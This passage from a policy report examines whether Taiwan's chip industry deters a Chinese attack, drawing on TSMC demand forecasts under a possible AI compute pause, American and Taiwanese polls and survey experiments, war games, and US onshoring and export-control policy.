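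Some current orders could be cut even without a pause. Wei said in July that each customer gave TSMC an honest forecast of its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every customer was planning aggressively. A shortage also gives buyers a reason to ask for more than they need. TSMC therefore sends staff to check that data centres are being built and have power, so that its chips do not sit in storage. Wei was confident that demand would stay very strong until 2029 or 2030 but did not rule out a dip before then.

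Investors' reaction would depend on how long they expected the pause to last. They would probably keep building through a delay of a few weeks or months, because data centres finished during the pause would be ready when it ended. An indefinite cap would be harder to wait out, so they would probably build less, but today's models already earn enough to justify some new data centres. Investors would cancel everything only if they believed that demand for those models was close to its peak.

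If governments announced a pause in advance, TSMC's sales might rise at first, because companies would have a strong incentive to buy accelerators before a freeze or production halt took effect. Those early purchases would make the later fall in sales steeper.

### Lower sales and lower dependence

A fall in TSMC's sales would not necessarily make the world less dependent on the company. Dependence means how much damage the loss of its chips would do and how quickly someone else could make them. In the middle case, a production halt would leave TSMC with $123 billion in revenue, about the same as in 2025. Even in the high case, its revenue would be higher than in 2024. Makers of phones, computers and cars would need its factories as much as before.

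Taiwan's dominance of advanced chipmaking also came before the AI boom. The 92% estimate of its share dates from 2023, when AI accelerators brought in only about 6% of TSMC's revenue. If AI orders vanished, TSMC would have nearly the same share of a smaller market.

A compute freeze would reduce dependence on Taiwan's chips most within the AI industry. A company that has to expand its data centres every quarter feels the loss of new chips almost immediately, but under a freeze it could run its existing accelerators for several years before it needed many replacements. A training cap would reduce this dependence much less, because inference would still need a growing supply of chips from Taiwan.

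Lower demand could also make Taiwan's factories easier to replace. While every leading-edge plant is full, none has room to take on Taiwan's orders, but a slump would leave idle capacity at Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants in Arizona. The Stimson Center predicts that American factories won't replace Taiwan's in the foreseeable future, partly because demand for chips will grow faster than American production. A long pause would remove much of that growth.

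But the American plants might not get built as quickly either. TSMC has nearly 20 plants under construction or planned, 13 of them in Taiwan. When analysts asked in July for a timetable for its latest $100 billion of spending in Arizona, Wei replied that it depended on the market. Making chips costs more in Arizona, so if orders fell, TSMC would have a commercial reason to cut back there first, though American political pressure would discourage that. If TSMC did cut back there first, a pause would reduce its sales and leave a larger share of its production in Taiwan than it now plans.

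## Surveys, experiments and war games

Americans are more willing to defend a country that makes advanced chips when chips are scarce, but the effect weakens once supply recovers. American support for defending Taiwan ranges from about 40% to nearly 80% across polls, depending mainly on the question. People in Taiwan are more willing to accept higher living costs to protect the chip industry if they hear that China is catching up. None of this evidence comes from China's leaders, whose expectations determine whether the silicon shield works.

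### What makes Americans willing to fight

Lin, Fu and Chang-Liao (2025), in *Chips and democracy*, tested part of the intervention route with two survey experiments on the American public. They compared how a foreign country's form of government and its chipmaking affect support for military intervention abroad. In a survey experiment, randomly chosen groups read slightly different descriptions, so researchers can attribute a difference in the answers to the detail that changed.

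Lin and colleagues found that a country's advanced chip production significantly increased Americans' support for intervention during a severe chip shortage, but the effect weakened when supply stabilised. Whether the country was a democracy influenced support more consistently. They conclude that there is some evidence for the silicon shield theory, but that chipmaking alone may not reliably win a country American support.

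A war over Taiwan would cause a much worse chip shortage than the one in 2021, so American support for Taiwan might rise once the fighting began, but by then deterrence would already have failed. China would decide whether to attack while chips were still arriving normally, and if its leaders judged American resolve by public opinion at that time, they might underestimate it.

The comparison between the two periods is also weaker evidence than the comparisons within each experiment, because researchers can randomize who reads about a chipmaking country but not when a global chip shortage happens. Other events between the experiments may have changed how Americans felt about foreign wars.

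A shortage of AI accelerators may not affect voters as the 2021 chip shortage did. The 2021 shortage stopped car production, which ordinary buyers noticed. TSMC can't meet demand in 2026, but the customers waiting longest are companies building data centres. Americans might care more about AI chips if they came to see them as essential to their jobs or to competition with China, but neither experiment tested that.

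Lin and colleagues also found that Americans were more willing to defend a country that had set up advanced chip plants in the United States. They suggest that people were partly thinking of American interests and partly rewarding a fair partner. This is evidence against the fear that TSMC's American plants will make the public lose interest in Taiwan. But people who approve of a partner that invests may not be willing to risk a war for one the United States no longer needs, so the effect might reverse once the plants can replace Taiwan's.

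Support could also weaken if Taiwan became a partisan issue. Two other American survey experiments presented Taiwan as either a Republican or a Democratic cause. This framing could shift support for diplomatic and military policies, but support for economic ties stayed bipartisan.

### Why American polls disagree

The Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) questioned 1,257 adults in May and June. If China invaded or blockaded Taiwan, 70% would support "military actions" to defend the island and 19% would oppose them. The pollsters then offered six arguments for defending Taiwan, three to each half of the sample, and asked the question again, and support rose to 78%.

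Three arguments for committing American forces were effectively tied in *Results from the Reagan Institute Summer Survey* (Anderson, Shaw and Classen, 2025). Of those who heard that Taiwan is among the world's largest producers of semiconductors, 71% said it made them more likely to support committing forces. Arguments about protecting allies such as Japan and about standing up for friends each scored 70%. The paper calls the chip argument the most effective, but its one-point lead is within the margin of error of about four points for each half of the sample. The argument about Taiwan's elected government persuaded the fewest people, at 60%.

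The chip argument can't explain the whole rise from 70% to 78%, because half the sample never heard it. Many of the people it encouraged must already have supported military action, since 70% did before hearing any arguments. About half of the rise came from people with no opinion, whose share fell from 12% to 7%.

Poll respondents ranked chips above democracy, but Lin and colleagues found that democracy mattered more consistently. The experiments deserve more weight on this point because they compare the answers of people who read different descriptions, while poll respondents had to judge what would change their own minds. A respondent who already supported Taiwan because it is a democracy might truthfully say that hearing this again made no difference.

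The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Grow More Supportive of Aiding Taiwan in a China Crisis* (2025) reports much lower support for fighting than for measures that would keep Americans out of combat. 43% of Americans favoured sending troops to Taiwan to resist an invasion, and 51% opposed it. They were evenly divided, at 47% each, on using the navy to break a blockade. In contrast, 77% would send food and medical supplies, 71% would impose sanctions on China and 63% would send more arms.

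In a larger poll of 2,507 people later in 2025, the Reagan Institute (2025) found that 60% supported committing American forces if China invaded. That was ten points below the institute's earlier figure for "military actions". The table compares the main results. The summer figures come from the Chicago Council and the rest from the Reagan Institute.

| What the United States would do | Date of poll | In favour |
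|---|---|---|
| Take "military actions" against an invasion or blockade | May–June 2025 | 70% |
| The same, after respondents heard arguments for it | May–June 2025 | 78% |
| Use the navy to break a blockade | Summer 2025 | 47% |
| Send troops to Taiwan to resist an invasion | Summer 2025 | 43% |
| Commit forces if China invades | October–November 2025 | 60% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the action each question described. "Military actions" could mean anything from escorting merchant ships to bombing Chinese bases, so people can support them while picturing something limited. Sending troops to Taiwan suggests a ground war. The Chicago Council's blockade question also mentioned the danger of a direct conflict between the United States and China, according to Kafura, Jin and colleagues in *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait*. The Reagan Institute's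 question did not mention any downside.

Earlier questions can also affect answers. Just before asking about defending Taiwan, the Reagan Institute asked each respondent nine questions about threats from China, including spying, technology theft or unfair trade, and purchases of farmland near American bases. These questions could have made people more willing to confront China. The samples also differ, as the Reagan Institute combined telephone interviews with an online sample that was not randomly selected, while the Chicago Council used a large standing panel run by the polling company Ipsos.

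When the Chicago Council asked Americans about possible policies towards Taiwan and let them answer "not sure", at least four in ten did so on every policy. Only 38% supported committing to defend Taiwan from invasion, fewer than the 43% who would send troops if an invasion happened.

News reports can make this support look firmer than it is. The Taipei Times opened its article on the Reagan Institute's summer poll with "nearly 80 percent", the figure for people who had just heard arguments in favour. It also said respondents supported deploying troops, which the question did not mention.

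Changes over time are more informative when the pollster keeps the wording the same. Between 2024 and 2025, support for committing forces rose from 48% to 60% in the Reagan Institute's polls. In the Chicago Council's polls, support for sending troops rose by seven points and support for breaking a blockade rose by ten. The United States became more dependent on Taiwan's AI chips over the same period, but chips may have had little to do with these increases, because Americans also became more supportive of foreign involvement in general. The share who wanted the country to take the lead in international events rose from 54% to 64% between the Reagan Institute's 2024 and 2025 summer surveys.

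The newest poll strengthens that suspicion. The Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), carried out just after the November midterm elections, found that seven in ten Americans thought it important for the US military to defend Taiwan, down from 77% a year earlier. Support for sending Taiwan military equipment also fell, as did Americans' ratings of their allies and their enthusiasm for engagement abroad. Orders for AI chips grew rapidly during that year, so support for Taiwan should have risen if dependence on chips were the main influence on public opinion. The poll can't show whether support would have fallen further without the chips.

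The Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), conducted in May and June, found that 66% thought Taiwan's security mattered to American security and prosperity. Of the six foreign policy issues listed, only Israel's security scored lower, by one point. Among those asked about Chinese threats, 74% worried that China would try to take Taiwan by force. The survey had no question on whether the United States should fight for Taiwan, so its results can't be compared with the 70% figure from 2025.

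Americans in the same survey were split on a deal that would ease limits on selling China advanced technology with possible military uses, in return for rare earth minerals and purchases of American farm products. Of those surveyed, 48% were in favour and 44% against. A president who loosened export controls to strengthen the self-harm route might therefore face less public resistance than the widespread concern about China suggests.

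Taiwan has support in both parties, but younger Americans may be less committed. In the 2026 summer survey, 72% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats said Taiwan's security mattered, according to Liberty Times Net (2026). On nearly every issue involving China, younger respondents were 20 to 30 percentage points less likely than older ones to express concern. If they keep those views as they age, future presidents will find it harder to win support for a war with China.

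These polls don't measure r, the probability of American intervention in the model. A president can order military action without majority support, and an attack on American bases in Japan could change public opinion within hours. But presidents do consider whether voters would tolerate heavy losses, and Chinese leaders can read the same surveys, in which Americans are divided on the questions that mention troops or a war with China.

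### What people in Taiwan expect and would pay for

People in Taiwan expect more American help against an invasion than Americans say they want to give, but not against a blockade. Kafura and colleagues compared the Chicago Council's results with a telephone survey of 1,298 people in Taiwan in August 2025. In Taiwan, 51% expected the United States to send troops if China invaded, while 43% of Americans supported doing so. If China imposed a blockade, 41% of Taiwanese expected the US Navy to break it, while 47% of Americans favoured this. The widest difference was over a formal US commitment to defend the island, which 76% of Taiwanese wanted, twice the share of Americans who did.

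Taiwanese confidence in American help depends partly on who is president. *Survey Reveals How Taiwanese Citizens View National Security*, published by Stanford University's Asia-Pacific research centre (APARC), describes surveys by Wen-Chin Wu, a political economist at Taiwan's Academia Sinica. More than half of respondents thought the United States would use force to defend Taiwan, but the share fell by about ten points after Donald Trump's election. Fewer than half thought the United States keeps its word. American dependence on Taiwan's chips did not collapse when Trump won, so people in Taiwan evidently don't treat that dependence as a guarantee of protection.

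In May and June 2024, National Taiwan University's survey service questioned 2,501 people in an experiment on what they would give up to keep Taiwan's chip lead. All of them read that Taiwan makes 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors and that many people believe this helps protect the island. Some then read that either China or the United States was spending billions of dollars to reduce its dependence on Taiwan and could overtake it as soon as 2029 or 2034. The survey service then asked everyone whether they would support restricting chip exports if doing so raised the cost of living by 10%.

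About half of the respondents who had read nothing about a competitor said yes, compared with 59% of those who had read about China. After adjusting for other differences between respondents, the estimated effect of Chinese competition was about seven percentage points. American competition had no statistically significant effect. Adding that the United States was also bringing foreign manufacturers to its soil made no difference.

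People in Taiwan seem to have reacted to the prospect of an adversary gaining an important technology. If they had cared only about keeping other countries dependent on the island, competition from the United States should have worried them at least as much, because the intervention route rests on American dependence. Some may also have seen American chip plants as a way to strengthen ties with Washington.

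Responses differed much more by party than by what people had read. The governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) emphasises Taiwan's separate identity, while the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) has stronger historical and cultural ties to China. Among people in their forties who had read nothing about a competitor, an estimated 69% of DPP voters would accept the higher living costs, compared with 41% of KMT voters. In separate analyses of each party, reading about Chinese competition had a statistically clear effect only among DPP voters. A government that agreed to limit the chip industry, for instance as part of an AI pause, might therefore face the strongest objections from DPP supporters.

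Older people were also more willing to pay. Overall, 66% of respondents aged 70 or over accepted the 10% increase, compared with 47% of those in their twenties. The gap narrowed to about 11 points after allowing for party and which text people had read. The experiment randomly assigned the texts but not people's ages or parties, so differences by age or party could partly have other causes. It also can't show whether today's young people will become more willing to pay as they grow older.

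Survey respondents can say they would pay more without having to do so. In Wu's surveys, support for higher defence spending in Taiwan dropped sharply when the question mentioned higher taxes. The 2024 question did mention a cost, but few people find it easy to imagine how a general 10% rise in prices would affect their household. The seven-point difference between the groups is therefore more reliable than the finding that about half would pay.

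Restricting chip sales, the experiment's remedy, could also weaken deterrence by reducing the harm China would do to itself by attacking Taiwan, as American export controls do. Respondents generally favoured barring rivals from buying advanced chips, were split on barring them from buying any chips and opposed restricting sales worldwide.

The same survey asked what would most influence whether the United States would defend Taiwan and whether China would invade. About 40% chose dependence on chips as the main influence on the United States, more than chose any other factor. Only 19% chose it for China, behind Xi Jinping's ambition at 38% and unrest within China at 21%. People in Taiwan thus appear more confident that chips would bring American help than that China's own need for chips would deter an invasion. But all respondents had just read that chips might protect the island, which probably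 raised both figures.

Taiwan's public is also sharply divided over TSMC's American plants, according to APARC. Some of Wu's respondents thought the investment strengthened deterrence and ties with the United States, while others thought it gave away the leverage behind the silicon shield. Lin and colleagues' finding about American plants supports the first view, at least for now.

### War games and the missing Chinese leaders

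Almost no comparable evidence exists on what China's leaders think about chips and war. Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang surveyed ordinary Chinese people online in June 2022 and June 2023. They found that Russia's invasion of Ukraine was associated with a modest increase in support for using force, including against Taiwan. Information about Western military aid to Ukraine counteracted that increase. This fits the idea that outside help for a victim can discourage aggression, but the study was not about chips, and the Chinese public does not decide whether to invade Taiwan.

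War games are meant to fill this gap by having players act as a government in a crisis. For *Taiwanese Silicon Shield*, a doctoral dissertation at Salve Regina University, Keenan Harris (2026) adapted one specifically to test the theory. (A different Harris co-wrote *Broken Nest*.) Harris started with SIGNAL, an experimental game about military posturing and nuclear escalation. For the new version, "SIGNAL: Silicon Shield", Harris added rules for the semiconductor supply chain to see how changes in it would affect stability between nuclear-armed countries.

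Concentrating chip production in one place significantly affected how players positioned their forces and how far they escalated. The dissertation attributes this to dependence raising the stakes, so that countries may feel compelled to use force to secure the chips or deny them to others. In its preliminary results, the shield delayed the failure of deterrence but made failure more likely in later rounds.

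This pattern fits the idea that dependence both restrains an attacker and makes Taiwan a more valuable target. Players might hold back while they benefit from the chip trade, then fight over the supply once relations deteriorate. The dissertation describes a similar shift in real relations between China, Taiwan and the United States, from exchanges that benefit everyone to zero-sum contests.

The late failures may also be a result of the game's format. Players who know roughly when a game will end have less reason to preserve trade in the last rounds, because they have no later rounds in which to benefit from it, whereas real governments face no final round. The designer also decides how much the chips are worth, and players respond to that value. The game can therefore show how people behave when chips matter a great deal, but not how much chips matter to Beijing.

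Chips play little part in the best-known war games about Taiwan. CSIS ran an invasion game 24 times for a report published in 2023. American, Japanese and Taiwanese forces stopped the invasion in most runs, but the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and many other ships. When Taiwan fought alone, China won. The game began after China had decided to invade, so it couldn't test whether the fear of losing chips would have deterred China.

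Its results still matter for the intervention route because they suggest that American intervention could decide whether China wins or loses, as assumed in the model of China's decision. They also show why Beijing might doubt that Washington would intervene, because even in a successful defence the United States would lose more ships than it has in any war since 1945.

CSIS later ran a series of blockade games, published in 2025, in which energy was Taiwan's greatest weakness. Natural gas ran out after about ten days. Fabs need a large, uninterrupted supply of electricity, so a blockade that cut off fuel could stop chip production without an attack on the fabs.

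Another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, ran a war game with NBC News in 2022 whose players included members of Congress and former officials. Neither side won quickly, and the team playing China set off a nuclear weapon near Hawaii as a warning. Such games can reveal options that planners have overlooked and show how a limited war might escalate. They can't show how likely war is, because organisers choose scenarios for what they might teach and run each one only a few times.

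The AI race exercise described earlier, in which computing power sometimes drove China's actions towards Taiwan, has the same weakness. Its players knew that AI was the subject, which would have encouraged them to think about chips. In a game about nationalism or Communist Party politics, the same people might have attacked Taiwan for other reasons.

Americans usually play the Chinese side in American war games. They may know China's military and politics well, but they don't risk losing power, wealth or their lives if an invasion fails, and they don't answer to the Communist Party if Taiwan moves towards independence. If Xi values the island much more than these players do, or fears a chip shortage much less, they would misjudge his choices in the same way however many games they played.

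## How Washington and Beijing have acted as dependence on Taiwan changed

Two American policies are imperfect evidence of how governments behave when dependence on Taiwan's chips falls. Onshoring is slowly reducing American dependence, and export controls have kept most of the best AI chips out of China. Neither policy has clearly changed how Washington or Beijing treats Taiwan, though onshoring hasn't gone far enough to be a real test. American support for the island has depended more on who is president than on chips, and China's largest military exercises have followed political disputes.

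### What TSMC makes in Arizona

TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 for a $12 billion plant, and its planned investment there has since grown to $265 billion, according to TSMC. It added the latest $100 billion in July 2026. The finished project would have ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). Trump put the total at $365 billion at a ceremony on 4 December, but TSMC said he had counted the July money twice, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

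Only one of the ten fabs is producing chips. It has made four-nanometre chips in high volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and its customers include Nvidia, Apple and AMD. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from it this year. It is unclear how much of Apple's demand this meets, because one device can contain several chips and Apple has not said what share of its supply comes from Phoenix.

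The table compares when TSMC began, or expects to begin, volume production of each process in Taiwan and in Arizona.

| Process | Taiwan | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nanometres | 2022 | Late 2024 |
| 3 nanometres | Late 2022 | Second half of 2027 |
| 2 nanometres | Late 2025 | By the end of the decade |
| A14, the next generation | 2028 | No date |

A fab can take years to start making chips after its building is finished. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that TSMC completed the shell of its second Arizona fab in 2025 but did not expect to start moving equipment in until the end of 2026. Engineers must then get the line to produce working chips reliably, and each customer has to test its own designs on it. Equipment should reach the third fab in September 2027. If that fab takes about as long as the second, it could be making two-nanometre chips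 in late 2028 or 2029.

AI chips made in Arizona will depend on Taiwan for longer because TSMC still does most of its packaging there. TSMC broke ground on a packaging plant in Phoenix in April 2026 and wants it to offer the necessary methods before 2029, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). If a war closed Taiwan's factories in 2027, Arizona could still make the silicon for accelerators, but few companies outside Taiwan could package it.

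The American plants also rely on TSMC's research in Taiwan, where the company develops each new process. The Stimson Center counts more than 300 companies in Taiwan's chip industry and thinks their closeness to one another is hard to reproduce abroad. The Arizona plants could probably keep running their existing processes without Taiwan for some time, but developing the next ones would be much harder.

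Intel and Samsung could also reduce American dependence on Taiwan. Intel is reportedly taking back 80% to 90% of production of the main processor components in a coming line of PC chips, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s $265B U.S. Bet* (2026), and Samsung is building a fab in Texas. But TrendForce reports that a fab costs four to five times as much to build in the United States. TSMC expected Arizona to have only about 30% of its capacity for two-nanometre and newer chips, even after completing its earlier $165 billion plan. The July expansion may raise that share, but TSMC is expanding in Taiwan too.

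### The 50-50 proposal and Taipei's reply

In September 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs and buy the other half from Taiwan. He argued that this would make Taiwan safer, because the United States could hardly defend the island if it had to get its chips from there during a war. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied that her negotiators had never discussed such a split and would not agree to one.

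The January 2026 trade agreement set no such split. Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide them with $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) instead calls the second sum "additional Taiwan investment". Adding the two sums would probably overstate what Taiwan promised, since companies could use the credit to pay for the investments they had pledged.

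The department also credits the agreement with TSMC's extra $100 billion in July, but TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, attributed it to demand from American customers. Both explanations could be right, because Taiwanese companies can avoid certain American tariffs only if they produce enough in the United States, and TSMC would have little reason to build ten fabs there if it did not expect enough orders to fill them.

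The Trump administration also has a target of 40%, but accounts differ on what it measures. The Stimson Center describes it as meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic production by the end of Trump's term, in January 2029. Lutnick had spoken of moving 40% of Taiwan's whole chip supply chain to the United States, which would be far harder. In February, Cheng called moving 40% of Taiwan's capacity "impossible", saying the industry had developed over decades and could not simply relocate. The target Stimson describes also looks out of reach, since by then TSMC may have only two or three Arizona fabs in volume production and its packaging plant may have only just opened.

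Taipei has accepted the investment but wants to keep the newest technology at home. After TSMC's July announcement, the government said it would work to keep that technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). Taiwanese law requires companies to get approval for large investments abroad, and an amendment passed in 2025 strengthened the government's power to refuse on national security grounds. In late 2025 officials described a test known as N-2, under which a plant abroad could use only processes at least two generations behind the newest in Taiwan, compared with one generation under the previous test.

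The N-2 rule's effect on TSMC would depend on how officials count generations. When Arizona starts making three-nanometre chips in 2027, TSMC should be making two-nanometre chips in Taiwan, along with A16, an improved process based on the same kind of transistor. Arizona will be two generations behind if A16 counts as a new one, but only one behind if it doesn't, which would break the rule. Taipei would find it hard to stop a project that an American president had celebrated in person, so it may apply the rule flexibly.

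TSMC has commercial reasons to start each new process in Taiwan anyway, because its researchers and most experienced engineers work there. It is building four fabs for A14 in central Taiwan and expects the first to start mass production in the second half of 2028, according to TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab*. Taiwan's lead over Arizona therefore doesn't depend only on the government's willingness to refuse Washington. But that lead wouldn't keep the United States dependent on Taiwan if American customers could manage with chips one or two generations older.

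### Export controls and China's own chips

The United States began restricting China's access to Taiwan's fabs before the AI boom. In 2020 it barred TSMC from using American tools to make chips for the Chinese technology company Huawei. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines used to make them, and it tightened those rules in 2023 and 2024. Despite these controls, investigators in 2024 found TSMC-made chips in Huawei's AI accelerators. Huawei had apparently obtained the chips through another Chinese company.

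Washington has since loosened the rules for some chips. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a TSMC-made accelerator one generation behind the company's best at the time. By the end of May 2026, officials had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list the chips as approved but not shipped. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Three people told The Information that Kessler had nonetheless pressed staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

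Beijing caused part of the delay by requiring its own import licences. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that it allowed ByteDance and Tencent to receive their first H200s in August. Washington was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required them to keep most of these outside the mainland. James also reports that Chinese-made accelerators now dominate the Chinese market.

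Chinese chipmakers have not matched TSMC, even with a large share of their home market. By late 2025 China's leading foundry, SMIC, was making chips close to the five-nanometre generation, but it lacked ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so its production was slower and more wasteful. Chinese engineers had reportedly built a prototype of such a machine by then, though it had not yet made a working chip. The smuggling of advanced chips suggests that Chinese companies still want more computing power than domestic suppliers can offer. In December 2026 senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China, according to the Associated Press' *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026).

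Sources give very different figures for how much of its overall chip needs China can meet. ISDP's *The Silicon Shield Erosion* says that China set out to produce 40% of its own chips by 2020 and reached that level in 2022. McKinney and Harris put the share at 6% in 2020. Production can't have grown that much in two years, so the figures must measure different things. The 6% probably leaves out foreign-owned fabs in China, but even that would not explain the whole gap.

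China remains a large buyer of Taiwan's less advanced chips. ISDP puts China's share of Taiwan's chip exports at 53.8% in 2023, down from 61.2% in 2020. Chinese factories put many of these chips into phones and computers for export, so losing them would hurt companies far beyond the AI industry. Export controls have reduced L, China's economic loss from a war, mainly in AI. Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 shows that it will give up some computing power now to rely less on foreign chips later.

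### What Washington has done

American strategy documents treat chips as a secondary reason to protect Taiwan. Trump's National Security Strategy of December 2025 says that Taiwan matters partly because of its chip industry but mostly because of its position between Northeast and Southeast Asia. It makes deterring a war over the island a priority, ideally by keeping a military advantage, and says that the United States "does not support" any unilateral change to the status quo. Biden's 2022 strategy was more firmly worded, saying that the United States opposed such changes by either side. In its public defence strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon did not name Taiwan but promised a strong defence along the island chain that includes it.

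Governments write these documents partly to influence foreign readers, so they don't prove what a president would do in a crisis. But an administration trying to raise r, the probability China assigns to American intervention, had good reason to stress Taiwan's chips if it thought they made the threat to intervene more believable. It gave more weight to Taiwan's location, which will stay the same even if the fabs move.

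Biden and Trump both supported TSMC's factories in Arizona but spoke about Taiwan very differently. Biden's administration gave TSMC $6.6 billion to build there, and Biden said four times in 2021 and 2022 that the United States would defend Taiwan, although his staff insisted that policy had not changed. Trump has pressed for far more investment, has accused Taiwan of taking America's chip business and won't say whether he would defend the island. Biden did not become more guarded as the Arizona project grew, which suggests that onshoring by itself does not make presidents lose interest in Taiwan.

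Arms sales don't follow chip policy closely either. In December 2025, nine months after TSMC promised an extra $100 billion, Trump's administration announced about $11 billion in weapons for Taiwan, the largest package ever. It then held back a $14 billion package that includes missiles and air-defence systems. Trump has said the second package could serve as a "negotiating chip" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

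The delay has lasted through three meetings between Trump and Xi. At the first, in Beijing in May, Xi warned that the two countries could come into conflict if Washington mishandled Taiwan. The Taipei Times' *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says* (2026) reported that Trump, asked about the weapons in June, said he was still "looking at that". In August Michael McCaul, a senior Republican in Congress, expected Trump to send the package to Congress soon, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). ABC News says Congress had already approved it in January. The two reports probably refer to different steps, because senior members of Congress review a sale informally before the president formally submits it.

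The second meeting, at the White House in September, started a dialogue on AI but settled nothing on Taiwan, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Days later, Taiwan's defence minister said American policy on arms sales had not changed, but the arms package was still on hold when the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

China's official account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), quotes Trump as saying that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Earlier presidents used the same words, and Beijing had wanted Trump to go further and say that he opposed independence. In Xinhua's English text, Xi tells the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan. ABC News, also citing Xinhua, quotes him as saying "keep doing the right thing", which would imply that Beijing was satisfied with American conduct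 so far, perhaps including the delay of weapons. The difference may come only from translation.

The intervention route predicts that Washington will protect Taiwan more firmly as it needs the island's chips more. In 2026 American demand for those chips reached a record, but President Trump treated weapons for Taiwan as something to bargain with. This is evidence against a strong link between dependence and protection, though a weak arms policy does not rule out the United States fighting after an attack. Trump's wish for a deal with Xi is a simpler explanation for the delay over weapons, and it may also explain why his administration loosened export controls.

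### What Beijing has done

Chinese military pressure on Taiwan has grown since the export controls began. Taiwan's defence ministry counted roughly 1,700 Chinese military flights into its air defence identification zone in 2022 and more than 3,000 in 2024. The zone extends well beyond Taiwan's airspace, and flying in it is legal. But the flights tire out Taiwan's air force and make it harder to recognise the start of a real attack.

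The timing of China's biggest exercises suggests that they were responses to political events. China surrounded the island with ships and aircraft in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. This was two months before the main chip controls. China held more exercises after President Lai Ching-te took office in May 2024 and after he gave a speech that October, and it began another in December 2025, less than two weeks after the $11 billion arms announcement. Beijing presented the exercises as warnings to supporters of independence and their foreign backers, and did not mention chips.

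China responded to the controls mainly with economic measures. It spent more on its own chip industry and restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that are used in some chips and that it almost monopolises. The Stimson Center notes that China's germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024. The restrictions let China put pressure on the United States and its partners with less loss to itself than a military attack would have brought.

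American intelligence agencies do not think China is rushing to invade Taiwan. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In their annual threat assessment in March 2026, the intelligence agencies said that China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed date for unification. These judgements are compatible, since armed forces can prepare for a war their leaders have not decided to fight. But they give little support to the closing-window argument that Arizona's progress should be making Beijing hurry. The agencies could be wrong, and China would try to hide a decision to invade.

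In the model's baseline, a fall in r of just over two percentage points is enough to trigger an attack. Trump's remarks about arms sales could easily have lowered China's estimate of r by that much, and export controls had already reduced L and raised D, the value of denying chips to a rival. Yet China did not attack, so the real gap between its expected losses and gains is probably wider than the model's 2.25, unless other changes offset these effects. A wide gap would make any single change in the chip trade less dangerous.

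Other changes could have offset them. In January 2026 Xi placed China's most senior general, Zhang Youxia, under investigation, after removing many other commanders. These moves may have made an invasion riskier. China's economy was weak, and Xi had reason to expect concessions from Trump without a fight. Diplomacy also seems to affect daily military operations. Taiwan reported one Chinese sortie around the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to ABC News, though a single day's count could be due to chance.

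### Whether onshoring weakens the shield or strengthens it

ISDP argues that American pressure and Chinese competition are moving chipmaking away from Taiwan and weakening the silicon shield, so Taiwan needs stronger defences. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Has the Shield Become a Snare?* goes further and says the weakening shield emboldens China. Both describe a plausible mechanism, but neither identifies a Chinese action that resulted from the weakening.

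The Stimson Center thinks onshoring could have the opposite effect. It believes the enormous sums that Taiwanese and American companies are investing together in AI give the United States a greater interest in Taiwan's security. The survey experiments by Lin and colleagues fit this view, since Americans were more willing to defend a country that had built chip plants in the United States. But the Stimson Center acknowledges that Washington's forceful approach has reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the United States, and thinks Washington needs to rebuild that trust.

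An American president could value TSMC's Arizona plants and still decide not to fight for Taiwan. At the December ceremony, Trump praised the Arizona project as the largest industrial investment in American history, and the White House expects it to lead to 10,000 permanent jobs at the plants. The investment strengthens the case for defending Taiwan mainly for as long as the plants need Taiwanese engineers, packaging and new processes.

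Both views could therefore be right at different times. For the next few years, the United States will have a growing investment in TSMC and will need Taiwan almost as much as it does now. From about 2029, if Arizona can make and package accelerators in large numbers, losing Taiwan would hurt American AI companies less. Lutnick's argument would be tested then, because having its own supply would make the United States better able to fight for Taiwan but also reduce its need to. Washington's conduct so far doesn't show which effect would matter more.

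### How moving production differs from reducing demand

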